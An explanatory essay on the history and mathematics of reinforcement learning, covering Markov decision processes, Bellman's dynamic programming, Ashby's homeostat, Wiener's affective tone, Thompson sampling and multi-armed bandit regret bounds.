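# Reinforcement learning from cybernetics to the alignment of language models

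## Agent, environment and reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving a number that rates the results, without being shown the right action. It grew out of the psychology of animal learning and the engineering theory of control, and researchers have applied it to board games, robots, lift scheduling and the large language models behind chatbots. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), defines it as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward signal. The vocabulary has stayed stable while the applications have changed. A newer textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), covers language models and reasoning systems in its later chapters but still begins with mathematics from the 1950s.

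A description of any reinforcement learning system has to specify the agent, its environment, the reward signal that rates its behaviour, and who or what sets that signal. The mathematics helps with the first three, but it takes the reward as given, so whoever builds the system has to decide who or what sets it.

### The loop

The agent is the system that chooses actions and that learning changes. The environment is everything the agent acts on and receives signals from. Sutton and Barto divide their interaction into numbered steps. At step t the agent observes the environment's current state, Sₜ, and picks an action, Aₜ. One step later the environment returns a reward, Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and a new state, Sₜ₊₁. The agent picks again, and so on:

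S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

A step can be a move in a chess game or a change in the voltage on a robot's motor, and need not last a fixed amount of time. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Policies are often probabilistic, and π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Learning here means changing the policy in response to the rewards.

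A Markov decision process describes the loop mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible rewards, and a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is described. A still photograph of a ball in flight doesn't meet the requirement, because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Adding the ball's velocity brings the description much closer to meeting it.

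One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. A search that starts on a low battery may run it flat, and then a person has to rescue the robot and recharge it. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue. The designer chose these values. If the reward for a rescue were −0.1 instead, the best policy might well be to search until the battery died and let people do the recharging.

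### Return, discounting and value

An agent that always takes the largest immediate reward can do badly, since an action also affects which rewards are available later. The quantity that the agent learns to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost in full. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. With discounting, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

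A world with two states, A and B, shows what the discount γ does. In A, the agent can take a reward of 0.5 and stop, or move to B for no reward and then collect 1, after which the episode ends. Stopping gives a return of 0.5 whatever the discount, while moving gives 0 + γ × 1 = γ. Moving is therefore better when γ is 0.9 and worse when it is 0.4, and the two choices tie when it is 0.5. The states and rewards are the same in every case, so the choice of γ, like the choice of rewards, helps determine what counts as good behaviour.

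Sutton and Barto ask their readers, as an exercise, whether adding the same constant to every reward matters. In a task that runs forever it does not, because every state's value rises by the same amount. In a task that ends, it can change which action is best, because an agent that lasts longer collects the constant more times. In the A-and-B world with a discount of 0.4, for example, stopping is best. If 1 is added to each reward, stopping yields 1.5, while moving yields 1 at once and 2 a step later, or 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8, so moving becomes the better choice.

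The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from it under a given policy, and a value function assigns a value to every state. The term has nothing to do with human values. With a discount of 0.9, the value of B is 1. The value of A depends on the policy. It is 0.5 for an agent that always stops, 0.9 for one that always moves, and 0.7 for one that decides by tossing a fair coin. Actions in a state also have values, so moving from A has a value of 0.9 even though its immediate reward is zero.

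A state's value is a prediction of the rewards that will follow from it, so it can be lower or higher than the immediate reward. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent moves at random on a five-by-five grid and loses 1 each time it bumps into the edge. Leaving one square gives a reward of 10, but the square's value is only 8.8 because the agent then lands on the bottom edge, where bumps are likely. Leaving another square gives a reward of 5, and its value is 5.3 because the agent lands somewhere better. Although values are defined in terms of rewards, a sensible agent chooses its actions by value. Rewards come directly from the environment, but values are much harder to obtain because the agent has to estimate them from experience and keep revising the estimates.

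### The Bellman equation and dynamic programming

The return has a convenient property. It equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the following step, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Taking the average over everything that might happen next turns this into a condition that ties the value of each state to the values of the states after it:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation for a policy π. Read from the right, it adds a possible reward to the discounted value of the state that comes with it, weights that total by the probability of the outcome, and weights the result by the probability that the policy picks the action. For the coin-tossing agent in A, the sum is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (0 + 0.9 × 1), which gives the 0.7 above. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the best achievable value, which in A is the larger of 0.5 and 0.9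 × 1.

Richard Bellman, an American mathematician, came to the equation through planning problems at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked for the US Air Force. Dreyfus reprints passages from Bellman's autobiography in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*. Bellman recalls that a colleague suggested multistage decisions to him in the summer of 1949, and that in the autumn of 1950 he chose the name "dynamic programming" to hide the mathematics from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research". "It was something not even a Congressman could object to," he wrote. The story is probably not entirely accurate, because Wilson took office only in 1953 and Bellman had already published under the name in 1952.

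Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, already uses the words state, policy and return. Bellman saw that a planner needs only a rule that gives the decision for the system's current state, and does not have to work out the return of every possible series of decisions. With ten choices at each of twenty stages, there would be 10²⁰ series to compare. The rule comes from his principle of optimality, that whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the resulting state. The best return from a state is therefore the maximum, over first decisions, of the best return from the state that follows, so the planner can solve for one decision at a time.

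One of his illustrations has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a single delicate machine. In Anaconda the machine extracts a fraction c of the remaining gold with probability p, and otherwise breaks for good. Bonanza has its own fraction d and probability q. With x gold in the first mine and y in the second, the best expected haul f satisfies

f(x, y) = max { p[cx + f((1 − c)x, y)], q[dy + f(x, (1 − d)y)] }

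The problem has no discount factor, but the risk of a breakdown has a similar effect because gold left for later may never be mined. The solution is a policy of sending the machine wherever the ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss is higher. Bellman cautioned that such a simple rule fails in more complicated problems.

Sutton and Barto credit Bellman with introducing the Markov decision process in 1957, and Ronald Howard with a second way of solving one in 1960. The older method, value iteration, starts from a guess at the values and applies the equation repeatedly. In the A-and-B world, with a discount of 0.9 and all values starting at zero, the first pass gives B a value of 1 and A a value of 0.5, because B's value was still zero when the pass began. The second pass raises A to 0.9, and a third changes nothing. Howard's method, policy iteration, starts from a complete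 policy, works out its values, switches each state to the best action under those values, and repeats until no switch helps. An agent that begins by always stopping in A finds that B is worth 1 and switches to moving, after which no further switch helps.

Howard (2002) recalled that the method came out of confidential work for the retailer Sears, Roebuck, and that he then spent about six months looking for a way to find the best policy without value iteration. He could not publish the real problem, so Howard (1960) explained the technique through invented examples, such as one about a toymaker.

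Both methods need the function p in full, and the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state, a problem Bellman named the curse of dimensionality. Modern reinforcement learning keeps the equation but drops the requirement to know p. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a retrospective on forty years in the field, describes realising the importance of this in the 1990s. His student Robert Crites was training a controller for four lifts in a ten-storey building, a system with more than 10²² states. Barto tried to write down the transition probabilities and could not, because they emerged from passengers arriving, buttons lighting up and lifts passing one another. Crites needed only a simulator that produced one plausible next state at a time. After 60,000 simulated hours, the learned policy beat the best dispatching rules the group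 knew of, though only in simulation, as they never tried it in a real building.

### Scores instead of answers

Most machine learning is supervised learning, in which the system trains on examples that people have labelled with the correct output. This feedback is instructive, meaning that it gives the right answer regardless of what the system did. A reward is evaluative, meaning that it depends on the action the agent took and does not show which action would have been right or whether a better one exists.

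In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, an essay in Communications of the ACM written after he and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, Barto explains the difference using a website that scores each film by its percentage of favourable reviews. A filmmaker cannot learn from the score alone what the film should have been or what would have improved it. To get higher scores, the filmmaker has to make different films and see how they do. Barto thinks "trial and error" is a misleading name for this, because an error, in the technical sense, is the gap between an output and a known correct output, and here nobody needs to know the correct output. He would prefer "trial-and-evaluation".

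Barto extends the comparison in his 2019 article. A critic may have a better film in mind, but can also judge from a general sense of dissatisfaction. The critic could even judge a film without seeing it, from its effect on someone who has. Barto concedes that this is bad practice in a critic, but it matches many cases in which reinforcement learning is useful. A coach can judge a tennis serve without knowing the nerve signals that produced it. Far more people and programs can therefore act as judges, since those that could never produce the right behaviour may still be able to score it. Such judgements also give the agent very little information per attempt, and Barto grants that reinforcement learning deserves its reputation for being slower than supervised learning.

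Evaluative feedback makes it necessary to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. Suppose an agent starts in A knowing nothing, with both actions at an estimated value of zero. It happens to stop and receives 0.5, but it cannot tell from this reward whether moving would have been better. If it now always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will stop every time and never find the reward of 1 available in B. A supervised learner in the same position would receive the label "move" and would not need to explore.

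The simplest remedy is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one now and then. If the agent has learned that moving is worth 0.9 but still picks at random one time in ten, half of those random picks will be stops, and its average return falls from 0.9 to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.88. In a world this small the agent could safely quit exploring after a few tries, but in a large or changing one it can never be sure that it has seen enough. Sutton and Barto describe the dilemma as unresolved after decades of mathematical work.

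### Where the agent ends

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This puts the boundary inside the body of a robot or animal. A robot's motors, joints and sensors belong to the environment, and so do a person's muscles and skeleton, because deciding to move an arm is different from the arm moving. An agent can also be one component of a larger machine. If the agent is a program that monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to the main controller, its environment includes the rest of the robot.

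The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of what the agent controls, regardless of what it knows. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still face a hard problem, just as a person may understand how a Rubik's cube works but be unable to solve it.

The same rule puts the source of reward outside the agent, wherever it is physically located. An animal's brain presumably computes its own rewards, and a program's score may come from a few lines of code on the same computer. Sutton and Barto count both as environment because the reward computation defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The theory assumes that this condition holds, but engineers have to ensure that it does. Calling the scoring code part of the environment does not protect it, since an agent's actions affect the environment.

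Reinforcement learning rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. They offer no proof, but support the hypothesis by pointing to how widely the approach has worked. If a task involves several things worth having, someone has to decide beforehand how much each counts relative to the others, as the can-collecting robot's designer did by counting a rescue as a loss of three cans. The reward should also reflect the final aim and not the steps that usually lead to it, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Later work on language models gave part of the job of setting rewards to reward models, networks that learn from human or machine judgements to output a reward, though someone still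 has to choose which people or machines do the judging.

### Three lines of work

The parts of this framework came from people who took little notice of one another for a long time. Sutton and Barto trace it to three lines of work that merged in the late 1980s.

The study of learning by trial and error began in animal psychology. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, in its 1911 wording, holds that responses followed by satisfaction become more likely to recur in the same situation, and responses followed by discomfort less likely. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that learned in a similar way, with a "pleasure" signal that made its tentative choices permanent and a "pain" signal that cancelled them. Such research became less common in the 1960s and 1970s, partly because many researchers believed they were studying trial and error when their systems were correcting errors against known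 answers. The physiologist Harry Klopf revived the subject from 1972. The common view was that living things mainly seek equilibrium, which they can reach through negative feedback, correction that shrinks the gap between a measured quantity and its target. Klopf argued that they try to get as much as possible of something, and that equilibrium is at most a means to it. An Air Force grant to examine his theory brought Barto and Sutton together at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s.

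The second line, optimal control, is the engineering tradition of Bellman and Howard, and it mostly involved no learning. Dynamic programming usually calculates backwards from the end of a process, while experience runs forwards, so few people connected it with learning. The third and smallest line is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a prediction towards a later prediction of the same quantity. Arthur Samuel used a version of it in a checkers program in the 1950s. His procedure for passing scores back from later positions to earlier ones is closely related to Bellman's, but Barto found no published evidence that either man knew of the other's work.

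Sutton and Barto date the full union to 1989, when Chris Watkins developed Q-learning. The method keeps an estimate for each action in each state and corrects it from experience, using Bellman's maximum in the correction. After moving from A to B, an agent shifts its estimate for that action towards 0 + 0.9 × its highest current estimate at B. Q-learning needs no table of probabilities and no backward pass, and if the agent keeps trying both actions, it ends up with the 0.9 that dynamic programming would have calculated.

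## The homeostat: feedback without reward

In the 1970s Harry Klopf rejected the view that living things mainly seek equilibrium. That view had one of its clearest mechanical expressions in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Cybernetics took shape in the 1940s around negative feedback. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", published in 1943 by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that negative feedback corrects. On this definition, a system has a purpose if it acts to reduce the gap between the present state and a goal.

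The definition covers a self-steering torpedo, a cat and a person reaching for a glass. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, treats this generality as the field's founding step. A later online notebook entry, *Cybernetics* (1996), is more sceptical. It accepts the likeness between animals and machines only at this very general level, and adds that animals also have control without feedback.

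An error signal of this kind carries more information than a reward. A room two degrees below its target needs heat, and the size of the gap shows roughly how much. But someone has to choose the target and connect the thermometer to the heater the right way round. If the heating came on whenever the room was too warm, the loop would drive the temperature away from its target.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

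The 1943 paper grew out of work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach an aircraft's height, and in that time the aircraft might fly two miles, so gunners had to aim ahead of it. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, recounts how Wiener and Bigelow, who began working together in January 1941, set out to calculate where to aim. Their predictor used an aircraft's recent track, and statistics on how earlier positions had correlated with later ones, to estimate where the aircraft would be after a fixed interval. As new positions came in, the machine compared them with its previous predictions and revised its forecast to keep the error small.

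Bigelow, a pilot, pointed out that an evading pilot has a limited choice of moves, because too violent a turn can break the plane. To collect data, he built a simulator in which a white spot of light travelled round the walls of a room and jumped at the corners, while a volunteer with a sluggish joystick tried to keep a red spot on top of it. People under pressure repeated their movements, which made them easier to predict.

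The mathematician George Stibitz, a visiting supervisor, called the results for forecasts one second ahead "positively uncanny". Warren Weaver, the official in charge, joked about bringing a hacksaw to look for hidden wires in the table legs. But these were laboratory results, and the predictor still had to work with radar and a heavy gun turret. A simpler design from Bell Laboratories, which did not use Wiener's statistics, did fairly well in field tests, and Wiener and Bigelow accepted that the war required deploying it. Pickering judges Wiener and Bigelow's project "not a success", and Asaro writes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that the machine never worked very well.

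The predictor was closer to supervised learning than to reinforcement learning, because each forecast had a correct answer, the aircraft's actual position a few seconds later.

### Four magnets

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, asked how a system could arrive at the right connections if nobody had wired them correctly. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) used the example of a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may sniff the fire, spit at it or walk almost into it, but later it settles at a distance where it is warm but not burned. Ashby thought of such learning as a search for stability. An animal has essential variables, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for it to survive. When one of them goes out of range, something in the nervous system changes repeatedly until the animal's behaviour keeps the variable in range.

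Ashby published the idea in 1940, and in the late 1940s he built the homeostat to demonstrate it. The machine has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each magnet's angle from its central position represents an essential variable. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end and picks up a voltage that depends on the angle. A valve turns this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the deviation. The current flows to the other three units through coils that pull on their magnets, so each magnet affects all the others and, through them, its own later movements.

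Whether the magnets settle depends on the direction and strength of each connection. The simplest case is a single unit that feeds its current back into itself. If inertia is ignored, the magnet's deviation x changes at a rate ax, where a depends on the connection. Over three seconds, a deviation of 10° shrinks to about 2° if a is −0.5 per second and grows to about 45° if a is +0.5 per second.

When a unit's magnet reaches about 45°, a relay closes and drives a uniselector, a stepping switch with 25 positions, each of which gives the unit a different connection. The switch advances every two or three seconds until the magnet returns within its limit. Four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Each switch steps through its positions in a fixed order, so the search is random only in that Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers.

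The homeostat therefore has two kinds of feedback. The currents act on the magnets continuously, while the relays change the connections through which the currents flow, but only when a magnet crosses its limit. The relay is the closest thing in the machine to a reward. It has two values, in bounds and out of bounds, and Ashby set the limit between them at 45°. The agent is harder to identify because all four units are alike and Ashby treated animal and environment as a single system that is either stable or not. In experiments where the operator controls some connections by hand and the uniselectors control the rest, the uniselectors and the connections they change can count as the agent, and everything else as its environment.

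### From disturbance to recovery

One of Ashby's recordings shows a single unit that feeds back into itself. The operator first pushes the magnet aside, and it returns to the centre. He then reverses the polarity of the connection, so the current that had been pulling the magnet back now drives it outwards. The deviation and the current increase each other until the magnet passes its limit. The relay closes and the uniselector steps to its next position, which happens to make the feedback negative again. The magnet swings back and the uniselector stops. A second push confirms that the unit is stable.

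The operator then reverses the polarity again. This time the uniselector steps through three positions that leave the unit unstable before a fourth brings the magnet back.

In a test with two units, the operator reversed the effect of the first on the second, and stability returned when the uniselector reversed the effect of the second on the first. The two reversals cancel because the sign of a loop is the product of the signs along it. Ashby also tried a test he had not thought of when he built the machine, joining two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could move only together. This made the system unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached settings that made it stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again because those settings suited only the joined magnets.

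Ashby called such a system ultrastable, and compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot to explain the word. An automatic pilot is stable. If the plane rolls to the right, the pilot moves the ailerons to roll it left. If a mechanic connects the pilot in reverse, it makes every roll worse and never corrects itself. A homeostat connected in reverse would also begin by making the roll worse, but the growing deviation would carry it past its limit and change its connections until one of them levelled the plane, provided the plane stayed in the air long enough. Ashby calculated that a designer would have to set at least a thousand parameters correctly to stabilise an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables, but would need to specify only about six things about an ultrastable one. In exchange, the ultrastable system has to spend time searching for connections that work.

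### The arithmetic of random search

Ashby showed that the homeostat's search for a stable setting could take an extremely long time. In one experiment he reversed a connection by hand from time to time, so that the homeostat alternated between two environments. The uniselectors kept stepping until they reached a combination that was stable in both. If any one setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in a given environment, and finding such a setting takes one second on average, then finding one that is stable in N environments takes an average of 10ᴺ/10 seconds. That is 100 seconds for three environments and about 320 billion years for twenty.

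He then asked how the time depends on the number of parts. Let each of N variables have a probability p of becoming stable in any given second, independently of the others. If all of them must succeed in the same second, the average wait is

T₁ = 1/pᴺ

If they succeed one after another, and each keeps its success while the next one searches, the average wait is

T₂ = N/p

If they all search at once and each keeps its own success, the wait is of the order of 1/p. With a thousand variables and a probability of one half, T₁ is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries, while T₂ is 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Ashby printed 8 minutes for T₂ and half a second for the third case, apparently because he multiplied by one half where his formulas divide by it. The formula for the third case gives 2 seconds, and a fuller calculation gives about 11 seconds for the last of the thousand variables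 to settle. These corrections don't affect his conclusion.

Ashby illustrated this with the last digits of the number plates on passing cars. An observer who wants to see the digits 0 to 9 in order on ten consecutive cars would have to wait for about ten billion cars. If other cars can pass in between, the observer can wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on, and needs only about a hundred cars (Ashby wrote fifty).

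The homeostat cannot keep partial successes, because every unit is joined to every other. A fully connected version with as many variables as the brain has nerve cells would, for practical purposes, never settle. Separate small systems avoid this problem. Ashby gave the example of a sea anemone that has learned to reject meat-flavoured filter paper on one side of its mouth but still swallows it on the other, where it has to learn again. But a brain has to coordinate its parts, which separate systems cannot do. Ashby spent the rest of the book on systems whose parts are independent for some of the time and interact for the rest. Keeping partial successes also requires a signal that shows which part has succeeded, and a single alarm does not show this in a machine whose parts all affect one another.

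### No memory and nothing to maximise

The homeostat keeps no record of which setting suited which situation. The only trace of its past is the present position of its switches. If it adapts to environment A, then to environment B, and then returns to A, it has to search again as if A were new. Ashby conceded this, and remarked that a child who learns two times three does not lose two times two as a result. When the homeostat does cope with two alternating environments, it uses one setting that happens to serve for both, rather than two settings and a rule for choosing between them. In Q-learning, by contrast, what the agent learns in one state need not erase what it learned in another.

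The machine also has nothing to maximise. Every setting that keeps the magnets within their limits is as good as any other, and the search stops at the first one, even if the next position on the switch would have brought the magnets back twice as fast. An engineer could turn the limits into a reward by giving −1 for every second spent out of bounds and 0 otherwise. A reinforcement learner with this reward would have much the same task as the homeostat. But it would estimate how much time out of bounds each choice led to, and it could learn to avoid states that usually led there, whereas the homeostat reacts only after a magnet has gone out of bounds.

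Ashby found a weak tendency towards better settings. When an ultrastable system comes to rest near a limit, a small knock is enough to push it past the limit and trigger a change of settings, while a system resting in the middle of its range keeps its settings after the same knock. Under frequent small disturbances, safer settings therefore last longer, although nothing in the system measures safety. The same process can favour insensitivity. In one experiment, the operator repeatedly moved one magnet through a fixed angle, and the second unit's uniselector kept stepping until the second magnet hardly moved in response. That setting lasted because a unit that barely responds to its surroundings is in no danger of crossing its limit.

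### Objections and replies

Some objections to Ashby's programme applied to any machine meant to learn. One was that a fully determined machine cannot change its behaviour spontaneously, as animals seem to. Ashby replied that whether a change looks spontaneous depends on what the observer can see. The homeostat, including its switches, is fully determined, but someone who could watch only the magnets would see its behaviour change for no visible reason. Another objection was that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby (1956) answered that a machine able to use information from its own experience has a second source of design, its environment. The glass-fibre test gives this answer a little support, because Ashby did not work out the settings that coped with the fibre.

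Ashby also listed ways the homeostat fails. It cannot cope with a sudden danger that gives no warning, because its settings don't change until a limit is crossed. It also needs a suitable pause between trials, since too short a pause cuts off settings that would have worked and too long a pause lets a bad setting do damage. Ashby argued that these failures counted in his favour, because he aimed to copy the living brain and animals fail in the same situations. A pike chasing minnows collides with a sheet of glass, and a stalking cat succeeds because its prey sees nothing alarming until too late. But almost any trial-and-error learner would fail against a danger that gives no warning, so the shared failure is poor evidence that brains work like homeostats.

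Ashby also listed a failure in which the limits at which the machine changes its connections do not match the points at which real harm begins. The system then "may seek an inappropriate goal" or do nothing while it is in danger. His example was a seven-year-old girl, described in a medical report, who could not feel pain. As a small child she had fractured an arm without complaint, and her mother had more than once smelt burning and found her leaning against a hot stove. Her capacity to learn may have been normal, but she lacked the signal that should have made her change her behaviour.

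Ashby later claimed, much more broadly, that all isolated systems governed by fixed laws move towards equilibrium. The online notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* gives a counterexample from physics, a class of chaotic systems that wander through nearly all their possible states and never settle.

### Wiener's affective tone

Wiener described a signal much closer to reward in a short passage of *Cybernetics*, the 1948 book that gave the field its name. He was discussing the conditioned reflex, the kind of learning by which Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at the sight of an object that had accompanied their food. Wiener proposed that such learning involves "affective tone", which ranges from negative "pain" to positive "pleasure". A rise in affective tone favours whatever processes are under way in the nervous system, and a fall inhibits them.

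In Wiener's sketch, separate mechanisms each signal an affective tone, and a "totalizer" combines the signals from a short recent period into one overall level. Wiener did not specify the rule for combining them. When the level is rising, the totalizer lowers the thresholds of processes in the nervous system, making them easier to set off. When the level is falling, it raises the thresholds. The lasting part of the change affects only processes that are active when the totalizer's message arrives. The message has no specific address, and Wiener compared it to a mine alarm that works by releasing a strong-smelling chemical into the air supply. He suggested that hormones might do the same job in the body, though he called this idea fanciful.

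Wiener's affective tone comes close to a scalar reward, since it is a single evaluative number that makes recent behaviour more or less likely to recur. His sketch also hints at a value function, because processes that accompany a rise in tone acquire a "secondary power" to raise it, much as a state can become valuable because of what usually follows it. But the thresholds respond only to whether the tone is rising or falling, and the sketch has no return to maximise and no rule for exploring. It also gives credit to everything active when the tone rises, whether or not it contributed.

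Wiener saw that the mechanism would work equally well with a badly chosen signal. In animals, natural selection determines what counts as pleasure, because a species that enjoys what kills it dies out. Until the species dies out, he wrote, even "the most suicidal apportioning of affective tone" would produce a definite pattern of conduct. In 1960 he gave a related warning about the purposes people put into machines. He claimed only that conditioned reflexes could work the way he had described, not that they do, and he left the design of learning machines to the engineers.

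## Thompson's two treatments: learning by experiment

Fifteen years before Wiener published *Cybernetics*, William R. Thompson of Yale's pathology department described a procedure that learned only from successes and failures. Suppose a disease has two treatments, nobody knows how often either works, and patients arrive one by one. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, Thompson (1933) saw no objection to "the use of data, however meagre, as a guide to action" if someone must act before more data can arrive.

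The agent here is the rule that assigns treatments, together with its record of past results. The environment is the patients and the treatments. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the investigators decide what counts as a success. Unlike the homeostat, the rule records what has worked and has a reward to maximise.

One plan is to give both treatments equally often up to a certain point and then drop the worse one, but until then half the patients get the worse treatment. Another is to always give the treatment that looks better so far, but then the effect of an unlucky start can be permanent. If the better treatment fails its first patient, its estimated success rate might be 1/3, and the estimate for a worse treatment that works 40% of the time could stay above that forever. The right balance between exploration (trying a treatment to learn about it) and exploitation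 (using the one that looks best) depends on how many patients are still to come, because the result from one patient can help only those treated later.

### Assigning by probability

Let P be the probability, given the results so far, that treatment A is better than B. Thompson's rule gives the next patient A with probability P and B with probability 1 − P. In *On the Theory of Apportionment* (1935), Thompson explained why he chose P and not some other function f(P) as the probability of giving A. A patient wrongly gets A with probability (1 − P)f(P) and wrongly gets B with probability P(1 − f(P)). These risks are equal only if f(P) = P. Thompson argued from symmetry and did not claim that the rule was optimal.

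Suppose A has had 3 successes and 1 failure, and B has had 1 of each. With uniform priors, meaning that every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start,

P = ∫₀¹ 20x³(1 − x) · (3x² − 2x³) dx = 5/7

The first factor is the probability density of A's success rate after its four results, and the second is the probability that B's rate is below x. The next patient therefore gets A with probability 5/7, or about 71%. If that patient gets A, a failure lowers P to 25/42, or about 60%, while a success raises it to 65/84, or about 77%. The failure changes P more because it is the less likely result, given A's estimated success rate of 2/3.

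Exploring raises the chance of giving the next patient the worse treatment. That chance would be 2/7, or 29%, if the patient were given A for certain. Under Thompson's rule it is 2P(1 − P), or 41%.

To avoid the calculation, Thompson made a machine from the lid of a cardboard box and some ball bearings, a few of which he had dulled with copper sulphate. In the example, the box holds five white balls for A and three black ones for B, one more than the number of trials of each treatment. The operator shuffles the balls, lines them up and reads from the left. A wins if two white balls appear before two black ones, which happens with probability 40/56, or 5/7. Another failure on A adds a white ball and raises the number of white balls that A needs to three, which lowers the probability to 25/42. A computer program can get the same result by drawing a random success rate for each treatment from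 its current distribution and picking the treatment with the higher draw, a method now called Thompson sampling.

Thompson tested the box on imaginary treatments whose failure rates he set. When one failed three times in four and the other once in four, the box chose the worse treatment 3 times in one run of 100 trials and 4 times in another. When the failure rates were three in four and one in two, it chose the worse treatment 23 and 14 times. He gave some runs a deliberately misleading start, but the box soon came to favour the better treatment. He ran each setting at most four times, so the figures are rough.

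In the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012), the statistician Don Berry points out that Thompson wrote in his 1933 paper of the "fraction" of patients to assign to a treatment, not a probability. Berry leaves open whether Thompson deserves some credit for the randomised clinical trial.

### Robbins and regret

The American mathematician Herbert Robbins posed the problem again, without citing Thompson, in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). He imagined a player who has two coins of unknown bias and wins a dollar for every head. The player's only goal is to win as much as possible in total, and he doesn't have to say at the end which coin is better.

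Robbins first examined a simple rule: keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. If the coins land heads with probabilities α and β, the long-run share of heads is

(α + β − 2αβ) / (2 − α − β)

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, this comes to 0.52. The player does slightly better than someone who picks coins at random (0.50) but wins 8 cents a toss less than someone who knows which coin is better. This gap never exceeds 17.2 cents, whatever the coins, but it doesn't shrink with experience, because the rule uses only the result of the last toss.

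He then gave a rule whose average loss does fall to zero. The player tosses each coin at increasingly rare times fixed in advance, for example coin A on tosses 1, 10 and 100 and coin B on tosses 2, 20 and 200. On every other toss, the player uses the coin with the better average so far. The fixed tosses prevent an unlucky start from permanently ruling out the better coin, and they become so rare that the average loss they add per toss falls to zero.

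Problems of this kind are called multi-armed bandits, after an imagined slot machine with several arms. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, measured a rule by its regret, the expected loss compared with always pulling the best arm. If μ* is the best arm's average reward, μⱼ is the average for arm j, Sₙ is the total reward after n pulls, and Tₙ(j) is the number of times the rule has pulled arm j, then

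Rₙ = nμ* − E[Sₙ] = Σⱼ (μ* − μⱼ) E[Tₙ(j)]

They proved that regret has to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n:

lim inf Rₙ / ln n ≥ Σⱼ (μ* − μⱼ) / I(j, *)

The sum covers the arms worse than the best, and I(j, *) measures how easily arm j's results can be told apart from the best arm's. For arms that succeed with probabilities p and p*, it equals p ln(p/p*) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p*)). The theorem applies to rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of n for every set of arms. Without that condition, "always toss coin A" would be a counterexample, since it has no regret when A is better.

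The proof compares a world in which coin B is worse than A with one in which B is slightly better than A and nothing else has changed. If a player has tossed B too few times, the results can't show reliably enough which world the player is in. A rule that neglects B in the first world would therefore neglect it too often in the second, where doing so is expensive. For coins with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the number of tosses of the worse coin must grow roughly as 12.3 ln n, or about 28 more for every tenfold increase in n. Those 28 tosses cost less than $6, whereas the switching rule would lose $80 in the first thousand tosses and $800 in the first ten thousand.

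Lai and Robbins achieved the lowest possible growth with upper-confidence rules, which judge a less familiar arm by how good it could plausibly be. For normally distributed rewards with a known standard deviation σ, the bound for an arm after i pulls is approximately

x̄ + σ√(2 ln n / i)

where x̄ is the arm's average so far. Their rule considers the arms in turn and pulls an arm if its bound is at least as high as the current leader's average. Otherwise it pulls the leader. Later versions simply pull the arm with the highest bound. An arm that has gone unused for a long time eventually gets another try because ln n keeps rising while i stays the same.

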